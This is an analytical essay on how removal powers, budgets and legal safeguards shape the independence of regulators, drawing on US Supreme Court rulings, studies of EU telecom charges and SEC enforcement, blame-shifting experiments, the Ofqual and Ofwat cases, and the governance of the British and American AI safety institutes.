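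Voting rules could make it less attractive for a president to dismiss commissioners from outside the president's party. Suppose a commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and every decision needs four votes. The president's party needs at least one vote from outside. If the president dismisses both members from outside the party, only three remain and the commission can decide nothing. The rule has to require a fixed number of votes, because the remaining three could meet a threshold of four-fifths of sitting members on their own.

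A quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, works in much the same way. It also gives the Senate some influence, because the Senate can keep a commission below its quorum by refusing to confirm nominees. The Congressional Research Service describes both devices and warns that they may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. They are therefore better at stopping a president from misusing a regulator than from disabling it. A president who wants no fines for an industry could prevent them by dismissing two members. The president could also replace the outsiders with more cooperative members of their own party, if the Senate agreed.

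Congress can also let an agency set its own budget, as the Federal Reserve does, but secure funding helps little if the president can fire the agency's head for spending it on an investigation the president opposes.

Duties to follow set procedures and publish information look more durable, because they bind whoever holds the office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. The Administrative Procedure Act already sets out how agencies must make rules and judge cases. Congress could add duties to publish evidence, drafts and reasons, which an affected firm could use to challenge a decision in court.

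This protects better against an unjustified fine than against a dropped case. Courts largely let the executive decide which offenders to pursue and how hard, so a firm's customers may have no remedy if a regulator quietly drops an investigation. A duty to publish the reasons for closing a case would at least make the decision public.

Congress could also take powers back from the agencies or abolish them, though Gorsuch explains why this is difficult. Congress handed over the powers by simple majorities, but a president who now controls them would have good reason to veto a bill that took them away, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

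### Bodies that advise, test or judge

*Slaughter* does not cover every public body. Roberts wrote that some offices carry no executive power, and he cited an earlier ruling that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. He added that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work but may not force them on the president.

A body that only advises or tests, such as an AI testing centre, might therefore still qualify for protection. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, would be a good test case. Sotomayor lists it among the agencies that the ruling may transform, but it could argue that it only investigates and reports. That argument would probably be weaker for a body inside a government department, because it would be working for the president and not for Congress. It would be weaker still if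 the body's findings had legal force. If a firm may not sell a product that fails a test, the tester is in effect enforcing the law.

The majority left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal at will. But it also held that the FTC uses executive power when it judges cases, and Sotomayor asks what makes the Tax Court different. The answer will matter most for mixed bodies such as the National Labor Relations Board, which mostly judges disputes between employers and workers but may have other functions too.

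The majority also did not discuss officials below the top of an agency. The Court has let Congress protect some of them from dismissal in rulings that go back to 1886, and civil servants' job security rests largely on the older cases. The government's lawyer accepted in court that the logic of its argument applied to these "inferior officers", and did not rule out that it applied to career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, was struck by the ruling's breadth, and the ABA Journal reports that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If later courts read the ruling that way, a president who disliked an agency's findings could dismiss the scientists who produced them as well as the agency's head.

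## Whether the division of powers reduces favouritism towards firms

Ministers who take regulatory decisions themselves can favour a firm directly. If an independent regulator takes the decisions, a government that can replace its head can use that power to help a firm it likes. Supporters of independent regulators expect autonomy to prevent such favours, but how far it can do so depends on who wants the favour and how they seek it.

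### How favours reach a decision

Governments have a financial reason to favour the firms they own. If a ministry owns the national telephone company and also sets the charges that rivals pay to use its network, a high charge brings the ministry larger dividends and a better price if it later sells the shares. Once a regulator sets the charge, the minister can no longer order a high one. But the ministry still owns the company, and the minister chooses the regulator's head and may approve the regulator's budget.

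Some firms get favours because of their political connections or their importance to the country, often as large employers. A minister who decides cases can drop one against such a firm. An autonomous regulator does not have to drop a case when a minister tells it to. But the firm can still complain to the politicians who control the regulator's budget and appointments, and a regulator that expects this may leave the firm alone without being asked.

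Favouritism can also extend to a whole industry, when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. This is called capture, and its best-known theorist is the economist George Stigler, who wrote about it in 1971. A few firms may each gain millions from a higher price while each customer loses a few pounds, so the firms try much harder to influence the decision. Ministers face the same lobbying, but they also hear from other industries and need votes. A specialised regulator deals with one industry every day, depends on it for information and often exchanges staff with it. Autonomy does not weaken these ties, and may make them matter more, because it reduces the influence of politicians who could push the other way.

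### State-owned telephone companies and their rivals

When a customer of a new telephone company calls someone on the old national network, the new company pays the network's owner to complete the call. A high charge protects the old company from competition. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Edwards and Waverman compared these charges from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries then in the EU. The average charge was 1.07 euro cents a minute across 101 observations, one for each country and year with data.

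They measured each regulator's formal independence by counting up to 12 safeguards, including fixed terms for its members, funding from levies and a role for parliament in appointments. Some safeguards counted as a half or a quarter, and the average regulator had about 6.5. Edwards and Waverman then estimated

charge = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *N* + *d* × *S* × *N*,

where *S* is the state's share of the old company, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the number of safeguards. They also allowed for the year and for how urban the country was, since networks cost less to run in cities. The most important term is *d*, which measures whether safeguards make more difference when the state owns more of the company.

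In the simple regression, *b* was 1.757 and *d* was −0.199, so a fully state-owned company charged its rivals 1.757 − 0.199*N* cents a minute more than a fully private one. A second method, meant to correct for unobserved influences on both charges and safeguards, gave a difference of 2.618 − 0.344*N* cents a minute.

| Number of safeguards | Extra charge under full state ownership, simple regression (cents a minute) | Extra charge, second method (cents a minute) |
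|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 6.5 (about average) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 8.5 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

State ownership of the company added roughly 0.4 cents to the charge when the regulator had an average number of safeguards. That was a large increase, since the typical charge was about one cent. Two more safeguards removed most or all of the increase. Safeguards made no detectable difference when the company was private, as one would expect if they mainly restrained a government that profited from high charges.

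The result did not depend on any single safeguard, and it held when Edwards and Waverman excluded the two most extreme charges. But 15 countries whose rules change slowly provide much less information than 101 separate cases would. A government that was keen on competition might also have strengthened its regulator and lowered charges for the same reason. The second method is supposed to correct for this, but it sorts regulators into three groups by their number of safeguards, so it may have the same problem. More safeguards still went with lower charges when Edwards and Waverman looked only at changes within each country. That rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, but not a change in a government's attitude that affected both safeguards and charges.

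The list of safeguards omits the rules on dismissal. A regulator whose members a minister could easily remove might still have scored well, so this study, like Hanretty and Koop's, does not isolate the effect of protection from dismissal. The list also includes adequate staff, an adequate budget and at least two years of operation, which may help a regulator do its job well regardless of who influences it.

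A regulator's formal independence does not always stop a government from helping its own firms. Cambini and Rondi (2017), in *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment*, summarise an earlier study they wrote with Bernardo Bortolotti. It found that in EU countries with weak political checks on the government, politicians are more likely to influence regulators to benefit state-owned firms, which raises those firms' market value.

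### Investment under independent agencies

In their own study, Cambini and Rondi examined whether independent agencies led utilities to invest more. They followed 80 listed companies in the same 15 countries from 1994 to 2004, including 37 in energy and 15 in telecoms. The rest ran water supplies, toll roads, ports and airports. On average, the companies invested about 11% of the value of their capital each year.

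In Cambini and Rondi's main estimates, having an independent agency instead of a ministry as regulator raised this rate by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points over the whole sample. The increase was 2.4 to 3.3 points in the industries that acquired agencies during the period, chiefly energy and telecoms. Investment had not begun to rise in the years just before an industry acquired its agency, which makes it less likely that the agencies were just a result of an investment boom.

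Cambini and Rondi found that the agencies' effect on investment did not vary detectably with the state's stake in the firm. If ministries had been favouring state-owned firms and the agencies had stopped it, one might expect private firms to have benefited most.

The effect of an independent agency on the investment rate varied with the government's politics. Cambini and Rondi scored governments from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). At the average score of 5.66, an agency raised the investment rate by only 0.48 points, and under the most right-wing governments in the sample the estimated effect was negative. Cambini and Rondi attribute this to political interference. They suggest that right-wing governments, which wanted less state intervention, clashed with the new regulators, and that the resulting uncertainty discouraged investment.

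That may be right, but the study records which parties were in power, not what those parties did to the regulators. Right-wing governments also have a reputation for being friendlier to business, so a fall in investment under them doesn't look much like favouritism towards firms. The study is better evidence for the claim that autonomy makes a government's promises more believable than for the claim that it makes regulators more even-handed.

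Even the effect on investment is open to challenge. In *Independent agencies, political interference, and firm investment*, a set of comments on the paper, Bijlsma objects that governments choose whether to create an agency, perhaps to signal that they will not interfere. Firms might then be responding to the government's change of attitude rather than to the agency. Cambini and Rondi tried to avoid this problem by predicting where agencies would appear from features of each country's politics, such as the rule of law and the stability of its government. Their method works only if those features affect investment solely through the agency. Cambini and Rondi tested for a direct effect and found none, but the assumption is demanding, since strong courts ought to reassure investors with or without a regulator.

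### Connected firms and the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cannot investigate every suspicious set of accounts, so it has to choose its targets. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) describes how politics can affect these choices. Congress sets the SEC's budget. The commissioners, whom the president appoints, set enforcement priorities and must authorise every enforcement action, so they can overrule staff who want to pursue a firm.

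*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that politically connected firms were less likely than others to face an enforcement action and received lower penalties when they did. According to International Business Times, the study examined more than 7,300 cases between 1996 and 2006 in which companies corrected their published accounts, a common trigger for SEC action. Firms that raised their contributions to politicians by $1 million over five years halved their probability of prosecution.

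Money helped most when it went to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC. Lobbying the SEC directly, or hiring lobbyists who had worked there, also helped more than other lobbying. This suggests that the SEC wasn't lenient just because the firms were larger or better run, since money spent on any politician or lobbyist would then have predicted leniency about equally well. Correia thinks the politicians may not have had to intervene, because the SEC may avoid a case against a well-connected firm if it knows the case could hurt its budget.

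In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel studied how firms respond to being investigated, using nearly two decades of SEC records obtained partly through a freedom of information request. Politically active firms increased their spending on lobbying by about 32% when an investigation began. They also redirected campaign contributions towards sitting members of Congress, the majority party and the leaders of parties and committees. This makes Correia's finding that firms with more connections faced less enforcement a little more persuasive, because if investigations cause firms to spend more, spending and enforcement should tend to rise together. Firms behaved as if the extra spending might work, but Steel did not show that it did.

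A firm that employs many voters may receive favourable treatment without spending money on politics. Heese compared firms that the SEC sanctioned for breaking accounting rules between 1982 and 2012 with other listed firms. Large employers were less likely to face action, even when Heese controlled for other measures of firm size, the quality of the firm's accounts, its political contributions and its distance from an SEC office. The result was the same when Heese matched the largest quarter of employers with similar firms that had fewer workers. Large employers' accounts were worse than average, so better accounting does not explain the leniency.

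Heese found that the SEC's leniency towards large employers was greater in presidential election years for firms based in closely contested states with many Electoral College votes. It was also greater for firms that employed much of the workforce in a high-unemployment district whose member of Congress sat on a committee overseeing the SEC. Protecting workers is a respectable reason for leniency. Heese cites research by Karpoff, Lee and Martin in which about 34% of firms that faced SEC action filed for bankruptcy, and innocent workers lose their jobs when that happens. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said in 2014 that prosecutors should consider such consequences. But concern for workers alone would not make leniency depend on election years or committee seats, since a job is worth as much to the worker either way.

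The evidence on the SEC's earlier checks is mixed. Its staff review companies' filings and send letters querying them, which can lead to an investigation. Heese found that large employers received fewer of these letters. But politically connected firms were more likely than others to receive one, even though they were less likely to face enforcement. Perhaps the staff examined connected firms carefully but the cases stalled before or at the commissioners' vote.

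Politicians could influence the SEC without giving it orders or dismissing commissioners. Heese's data end in 2012 and Correia's in 2006, well before *Trump v. Slaughter*. A commissioner who wants to pursue a firm close to the White House now has to fear dismissal as well as a budget cut.

These studies show that favouritism can survive in an autonomous regulator, but they don't compare regulators with ministries. Politicians might well have shown more favouritism if they had prosecuted firms themselves. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, warns against assuming that delegation improves enforcement and argues for weighing its supposed benefits against its drawbacks.

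### Influence by the whole industry

Capture is difficult to measure because a regulator that often agrees with firms may simply think they are right. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore rely on indirect signs, as they do for independence from politicians. They consider contacts between the regulator and the firms, staff moving between them, and whether the regulator has enough money and a suitable organisation for its work. A regulator with too few engineers may have to accept the industry's figures even if it has no wish to favour the industry.

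By these measures, the movement of staff at the SEC is concerning. International Business Times reported that since 2001, more than 400 former SEC officials had declared plans to represent firms before the agency. Firms may hire them mainly for their knowledge of the rules, which would be harmless. Correia found that lobbyists with SEC experience were especially effective, which could reflect either that knowledge or favours between former colleagues.

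An industry can also exploit an independent regulator that has no wish to help it. *Capital Structure and Regulation* (Bortolotti, Cambini, Rondi and Spiegel, 2010) studied listed European utilities and found that they tended to carry more debt if they were privately controlled and had an independent regulator. Higher debt led to higher regulated prices, but higher prices did not lead to more debt. This fits a theory that such firms borrow strategically, because a regulator that must keep the electricity on cannot easily let an indebted supplier fail and so allows it a higher price. Firms can also borrow more safely when they trust the regulator not to cut prices suddenly. A regulator's promise not to do so, which attracts investment, may therefore also give firms a way to raise prices.

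The strength of industry influence also varies between countries whose laws look similar. *The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism* (Guardiancich and Guidi, 2014) reports the political scientist Mark Thatcher's comparison of Britain, France and Germany. EU rules gave regulators more formal independence in all three countries, but in practice the state kept a role in French regulation and industry kept one in Germany.

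### Removal as a remedy for capture

If industry influence is the main danger, security from dismissal may protect a head who favours the firms. Such a head, with a seven-year term, can let firms overcharge for seven years. Customers can't vote the head out, but a minister who might lose their votes has a reason to replace a head who has become too close to the industry. On this view, a removable head is a safeguard against capture, and the protections that keep politicians out leave firms with less competition for influence over the regulator.

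Maggetti has suggested that a regulator's independence from politicians tends to trade off against its independence from firms. In a passage that Guardiancich and Guidi quote, Maggetti writes that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of firms. Building on this idea, Hanretty and Koop tested whether regulators are more independent of politicians in economies where firms coordinate closely with one another and with the state, since regulators there might be closer to firms. They found no significant link. But they measured independence by how long chief executives stayed in office, so their test provides little evidence about whether political control reduces capture.

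The argument also assumes that the minister is less likely than the head to favour the industry. Suppose that 20% of heads are captured. If no one can remove them, the industry gets its way in 20% of cases. Suppose instead that a minister can remove the head at will and always gets the decision they want. The industry then gets its way whenever the minister favours it.

Removal for cause falls between these two. Suppose a quarter of captured heads leave proof of misconduct, such as a secret payment, and that a minister who does not favour the industry dismisses them and appoints an honest successor. If 30% of ministers favour the industry, the other 70% remove 3.5 of every 20 captured heads, and 16.5 remain. (These figures are invented, and they assume that ministers and heads are captured independently of each other.)

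| Rule on removal | Industry gets its way if 30% of ministers favour it | Industry gets its way if 10% of ministers favour it |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 20% | 20% |
| Removal for cause | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Removal at will | 30% | 10% |

Removal at will is the best rule if ministers are harder to influence than regulators, and the worst if they are easier to influence. Removal for cause helps a little in both situations, because a minister who favours the industry cannot remove an honest head. But it also doesn't let a minister remove a head who sincerely believes that whatever is good for the firms is good for the country, which is probably the more common form of capture. And if the same lobbyists influence both the minister and the head, as seems likely, the minister will tend to be least willing to act when the head is most captured.

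Edwards and Waverman's results bear on this argument, though they did not set out to test it. Where the state owned the telephone company, the government itself was the likely source of favouritism, and a regulator with more protection from politicians treated rivals better. Where the company was private, the charge should have risen with the number of safeguards if independence exposed the regulator to capture, but it did not rise detectably. The estimated increase in the simple regression was 0.004 cents per safeguard, with a standard error of 0.036. Two extra safeguards could still have added as much as 0.15 cents, so the study does not rule out a modest amount of capture.

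The research on the SEC counts more clearly against removal at will, at least in the United States. Much of the favouritism that Correia and Heese found seems to have come through elected politicians, and a stronger power of dismissal would increase their influence. In Britain, the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority in 2025 with a former Amazon executive, which is not what one would expect of a government using its power against industry influence, though a minister facing angry customers might use it differently.

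A better test would compare similar regulators under different rules on removal. Neither European study does this, since Edwards and Waverman left dismissal out of their list and Cambini and Rondi's main measure records only whether an agency existed.

Steel proposes two remedies for industry influence that do not involve the head's job: stronger disclosure of lobbying about enforcement cases and a role for outside groups in overseeing enforcement. If the public could see that a firm under investigation had lobbied members of the committee that oversees the regulator, both the members and the regulator would find it harder to let the case be dropped quietly.

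## Whether governments can distance themselves from unpopular decisions

Ministers sometimes delegate a decision to a regulator so that the public blames the regulator for unpopular results. This blame-shifting may be harder for a government that chooses and can dismiss the regulator's head, because voters can ask why it chose that person or kept them in the job.

### What a politician gains and gives up

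Niccolò Machiavelli advised princes in the sixteenth century to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favours themselves. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, applied a similar idea to the US Congress. He asked why Congress sets up regulatory agencies instead of writing laws for the courts to enforce, though he did not claim to have settled the question. One possible answer is that legislators can promise something popular and leave an agency to decide who bears the burden.

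The US Clean Air Act is a common example. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how legislators took credit for promising healthy air by fixed deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency could not meet the deadlines without drastic steps, such as taking most cars off the road in Southern California. Legislators then blamed the agency for missing them and for the burdens it imposed.

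The political scientist Christopher Hood calls this kind of delegation an "agency strategy" for avoiding blame. It can benefit politicians even if they give up as much credit as blame, because voters respond more strongly to failure than to success. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) cites research on English councils that found voters punished poor performance more than they rewarded good performance.

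Let *B* be the votes a minister would lose by taking a decision and *C* the votes it would win. After delegating, the minister still gets a share *b* of the blame and a share *c* of the credit, and loses control worth *K*. Delegating is better than deciding if

(1 − *b*)*B* > (1 − *c*)*C* + *K*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rise in water bills would lose 100,000 votes and the cleaner rivers it pays for would win 40,000. If a minister who delegates the decision to a regulator still gets 40% of the blame and half of the credit, delegating saves 60,000 votes and gives up 20,000. The minister gains by delegating unless control over the decision is worth more than 40,000 votes to them. For a price cut that would win 100,000 votes and lose 10,000, delegating saves only 6,000 votes and gives up 50,000. A minister would therefore like to delegate the rises and keep the cuts, but a regulator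 with power over prices usually decides both.

A minister may delegate a decision to avoid blame for it or because the regulator knows more, and voters often cannot tell which. If they knew the motive was to avoid blame, they would blame the minister for delegating. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model a politician who can leave a choice to an expert official, and identify conditions under which delegating gives the politician plausible deniability.

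### Who gets punished in the laboratory

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested blame-shifting on students in Zurich, who played for money in groups of four. One student, the decider, could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split, with nine points each for the decider and a second student and one point each for the other two. The decider could also hand the choice to the second student, who could not refuse it. One of the two students who would lose from the unfair split could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

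Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves received an average punishment of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the second student chose it, the deciders received 1.31 points and the second student 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In another version, the groups played ten rounds, and the losers did not learn to punish delegators more. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

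Delegating to a person also protected deciders from punishment better than leaving the choice to chance. When they could delegate only to a die, and the die produced the unfair split, their punishment was 2.98 points.

The second student gained exactly as much from the unfair split as the decider did, and everyone knew it. This suggests that a minister might escape blame even when the regulator's head clearly wants the same outcome. But the deciders could not choose or dismiss the second student, whereas governments usually keep both powers over a regulator's head.

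### Why visible control brings blame back

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that gives each person a share of the blame in proportion to how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their experiment, this measure predicted punishment better than explanations based on unequal payoffs or bad intentions.

Suppose voters think there is a 40% chance of a steep rise in water bills. The minister then leaves the decision to a neutral regulator, who has a 50% chance of choosing the rise, and the regulator does choose it. The minister raised the probability by 10 points and the regulator by the other 50, so the minister's share of the blame is 10/60, or 17%. If the minister instead appoints someone who has campaigned for higher bills and is 90% likely to choose the rise, the minister's share is 50/60, or 83%. (These figures are also invented.)

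A minister who can dismiss the head at will should find it harder to distance themselves from the regulator's decisions, because voters can take any decision the minister lets stand as one the minister accepts. If the law allows removal only for cause, the minister has an excuse, because they cannot dismiss the head over policy. Hanretty and Koop suggest that politicians may respect a regulator's independence partly because doing so lets them shift blame to it. US presidents have largely lost this excuse since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

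Ministers benefit most when they influence a decision without anyone knowing, because they give up little control and still escape most of the blame. They therefore have good reason to prefer a telephone call to a written instruction. When they expect their influence to be popular, they have an incentive to make it public, as with the change of chair at the Competition and Markets Authority.

Voters may not reason as carefully as Bartling and Fischbacher's measure implies. By that measure, legislators who leave an agency no choice should keep all the blame. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that games about dividing money measure blame only indirectly, because the players may not think an unequal split is wrong. Hill instead gave people short stories about legislators and agencies and asked directly how blameworthy each was. Participants blamed the legislators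 significantly less when they had delegated, even if the agency had no real power to change the outcome. If Hill is right, politicians can avoid some blame even by delegating to a regulator that follows their orders.

### Experiments on failing public services

James and colleagues tested whether delegation reduces the blame politicians receive, using a sample of 1,000 people in England. Participants looked at photographs of badly damaged roads in an imaginary town and rated how far its politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 80.6 among those who read that the politicians managed the roads day to day, and 76.4 among those who read that managers in a separate council unit did. The difference was 4.2 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 7.8).

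Contracting road management to a private firm gave politicians no clear benefit, with their blame score at 77.9. People may have blamed them for choosing the firm, which Hood calls blame reversion because the blame returns to the politicians who tried to pass it on. But politicians' blame scores differed by only 1.5 points between the firm and the council unit, which could easily be chance. Blame was lowest, at 75.4, among people who had read nothing about who managed the roads, so politicians might do better to keep quiet about the arrangements than to advertise the delegation.

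Delegation reduced blame by about 5% in this experiment, compared with 69% in the Zurich laboratory. One likely reason is that a council that delegates road repairs still sets their budget, and participants knew that the politicians funded the work. The blame score included questions about the budget and the standard of the roads as well as the damage. A minister who sets a regulator's aims and budget is in much the same position. The council unit also had far less independence than a typical regulator, so delegating to a regulator may reduce blame for a minister by more than it did here.

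*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in a Western country, Hong Kong and South Korea. Unlike the original, it found that contracting out to private firms reduced blame, though blame-shifting was generally weaker in East Asia. The larger sample favours the newer result, but the effect may also depend on what people in each place think of private contractors.

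Research mostly suggests that people blame officials more than politicians for poor public services. Piatak, Mohr and Leland (2017) found that people blamed whoever provided a service directly. In Germany, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, told 2,277 people that satisfaction with street cleaning had risen or fallen. People held the cleaning service more responsible than the mayor in both cases, but they held the mayor more responsible for an improvement than for a decline. If that is typical, politicians who delegate may lose less credit than Fiorina's theory implies. It is less certain that adding more layers between politicians and providers helps politicians avoid blame, because Marvel and Girth (2015) found only mixed support for the idea that blame depends on the number of layers.

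None of these experiments varied who could dismiss the head of the service. *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2024) did, but it measured perceived accountability instead of blame. In the study, 5,387 Americans read about a banking regulator's proposal and rated, from 1 to 7, how accountable the regulator was "to people like you". The average rating was 3.43 if the president appointed the officials, could fire them for any reason and had to approve their rules, and 3.67 if the regulator was insulated from the president. The highest average, 3.82, came from people who read only neutral details, such as the address of the regulator's headquarters. When only the removal rule differed, the regulator scored 0.25 points higher if officials could be fired only for cause than if they could be fired at will, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold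 for statistical significance.

These Americans did not share Chief Justice Roberts's view that presidential control makes regulators more accountable. They might distrust a regulator that the president controls and still blame the president for its bad decisions.

### Dismissal after a failure

The power to dismiss a regulator's head can also help a government avoid blame after something has gone wrong. The political scientist Pendleton Herring wrote in 1940 that a president should act like a commander whose generals answer for particular objectives and can be "disgraced and removed" if they fail. *The blame-avoiding effect of sanction-based accountability and its boundary conditions* reports survey experiments with 1,677 people, in which those in charge received less blame if they punished the body they oversaw. The effect was stronger when results had got worse, and weaker among people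 who already distrusted those in charge.

An independent regulator whose head can be removed by ministers is useful to them in two ways. They can point to the regulator's independence while a policy is unpopular, and dismiss its head if the policy collapses. But dismissing the head over a decision shows that ministers had some power over the regulator all along, which may make the claim of independence less convincing next time.

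### School grades in England, 2020

Ofqual regulates school examinations in England. Ministers choose its leaders, and the law requires it to take account of government policy when the Education Secretary directs it to. After the pandemic closed schools in 2020, ministers and Ofqual both made decisions that led to that summer's grades.

| Date in 2020 | Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Cancel the summer exams | Education Secretary |
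| 31 March | Base grades on teachers' judgements, with results similar overall to earlier years | Education Secretary, in a direction to Ofqual |
| April to August | Design a statistical model to adjust teachers' grades | Ofqual |
| 11 August | Let students appeal on the basis of mock exams | Education Secretary |
| 17 August | Drop the model and accept teachers' grades | Ofqual, with the government's agreement |

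Teachers' generous assessments would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% the year before. Any method that kept to the earlier share would have had to remove about a third of the top grades that teachers proposed. The minister's direction therefore meant that many students would almost inevitably be disappointed, and Ofqual's model determined which ones.

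The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could lower an excellent student's grade if the school had rarely produced one. It kept teachers' grades for very small classes, which were more common in private schools. About 39% of the A-level grades released on 13 August were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested outside the Department for Education in London, not at Ofqual's offices in Coventry, and the government and Ofqual backed down within four days.

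Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, apologised, but said that Ofqual had assured him the system was robust. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs in September that Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting it further. He thought the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept grades awarded this way.

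Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because the Prime Minister wanted new official leadership there. Taylor stepped down at the end of the year. Williamson remained Education Secretary until a reshuffle in September 2021.

The people who left were mostly officials, so by that measure blame-shifting worked for over a year, although nobody has shown that ministers forced Collier out. It worked much less well with the public. Protesters went straight to the minister's department, and ministers had to abandon their policy. Ofqual was responsible for serious faults in the model, but it was carrying out a ministerial direction.

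### The abolition of Ofwat

Ofwat limits what water companies in England and Wales may charge. In 2019 it decided that average bills should fall by about 12% over the next five years, before inflation. When it set the next limits in December 2024, the public was angry about sewage in rivers and the companies needed heavy investment. Ofwat allowed an average rise of 36% before inflation.

Contrary to the theory, distance from Ofwat did not let the government leave it to take the blame. Ministers commissioned a review of the water industry by Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. In July 2025 Cunliffe recommended replacing Ofwat, and the Environment Secretary, Steve Reed, announced the same day that the government would abolish it. Reed promised a single, stronger regulator that would also take over the water work of other agencies. Ofwat's chief executive, David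 Black, left the following month.

Ministers can pass blame downwards by abolishing a regulator, on a larger scale than by dismissing one person. James and colleagues also cite Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's finding that public inquiries sometimes move blame from ministers to agencies. But by announcing the abolition, Reed conceded that voters expected the government to fix the water industry, whoever set the bills. The government is also now responsible for designing the new regulator and choosing its leaders, so ministers will find it hard to distance themselves from it if bills or pollution rise again.

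Public bodies also try to pass blame up to central government. James and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the political scientist Peter Mortensen, in which local units of government tried to escape local criticism this way. A regulator can likewise blame ministers if they set its aims or budget, as Taylor did before MPs in 2020.

### Whether distance is worth having

Critics of blame-shifting, including Roberts, object that voters cannot tell whom to punish. A politician who expects to escape punishment also has less reason to take care. Giving ministers more visible control may not solve this problem. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos argues that American voters know less, and follow their party more, than the Supreme Court assumes, so clearer presidential control over agencies makes them only slightly better at holding politicians to account.

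The counterargument is that politicians will put off some necessary but very unpopular decisions if they must take all the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher give the example of failing companies that hire a temporary executive to make painful cuts and then leave, so that the permanent boss does not inherit the resentment. They also quote the economist Roland Vaubel's claim that governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat for harsh measures. The Bank of England raised interest rates from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, which greatly increased many people's mortgage payments. A Chancellor approaching an election might well have raised rates more slowly.

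Distance from government does not guarantee that a regulator will take unpopular decisions. Ofwat cut bills in 2019, although higher bills could have paid for earlier investment, and it then had to allow a much larger rise. A regulator's head who hopes for another term, or fears for the regulator's future, may dislike unpopularity almost as much as a minister does.

The Zurich experiment gives defenders of delegation some support, because it suggests that shifting blame does less harm when the blame falls on whoever actually made the choice. When the losers could punish, 63% of groups ended up with the fair split if the decider had to choose personally, and 61% if the decider could delegate. Deciders who delegated escaped most of the punishment, but it fell on the person they had delegated to, who could choose the fair split and often did.

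Voters cannot punish a regulator's head directly, so they depend on the government to hold the head to account. A government that gave the regulator secret instructions can then dismiss the head for following them. Publishing any direction to a regulator makes this harder. Williamson's direction to Ofqual in March 2020 was a public letter, so MPs could see that the minister, not Ofqual, had required grades to resemble those of earlier years.

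## How AI safety institutes are controlled now

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks for governments. Most cannot compel or penalise companies, so they are not independent regulators, and most also lack the legal protections that such regulators have. A minister can usually lawfully decide what an institute studies, what it publishes and who leads it.

Two institutes that began in this position in November 2023 have since had very different histories. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Biden administration founded the American one as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

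| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of a standards agency, with no statute of its own | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own |
| Parent ministry | Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (as of June 2026) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
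| Head | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director since September 2025 |
| Appointment and removal | By the government, with no fixed term or legal grounds for removal | By the government, with no fixed term or legal grounds for removal |
| Powers over companies | None of its own; companies agree to tests | None of its own; companies agree to tests |
| Publication | White House officials restricted it in June 2026 | Publishes regularly, but has no legal right to |

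The budgets differ far more than the legal positions. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models it tests have become far more capable. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

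### The American centre under two presidents

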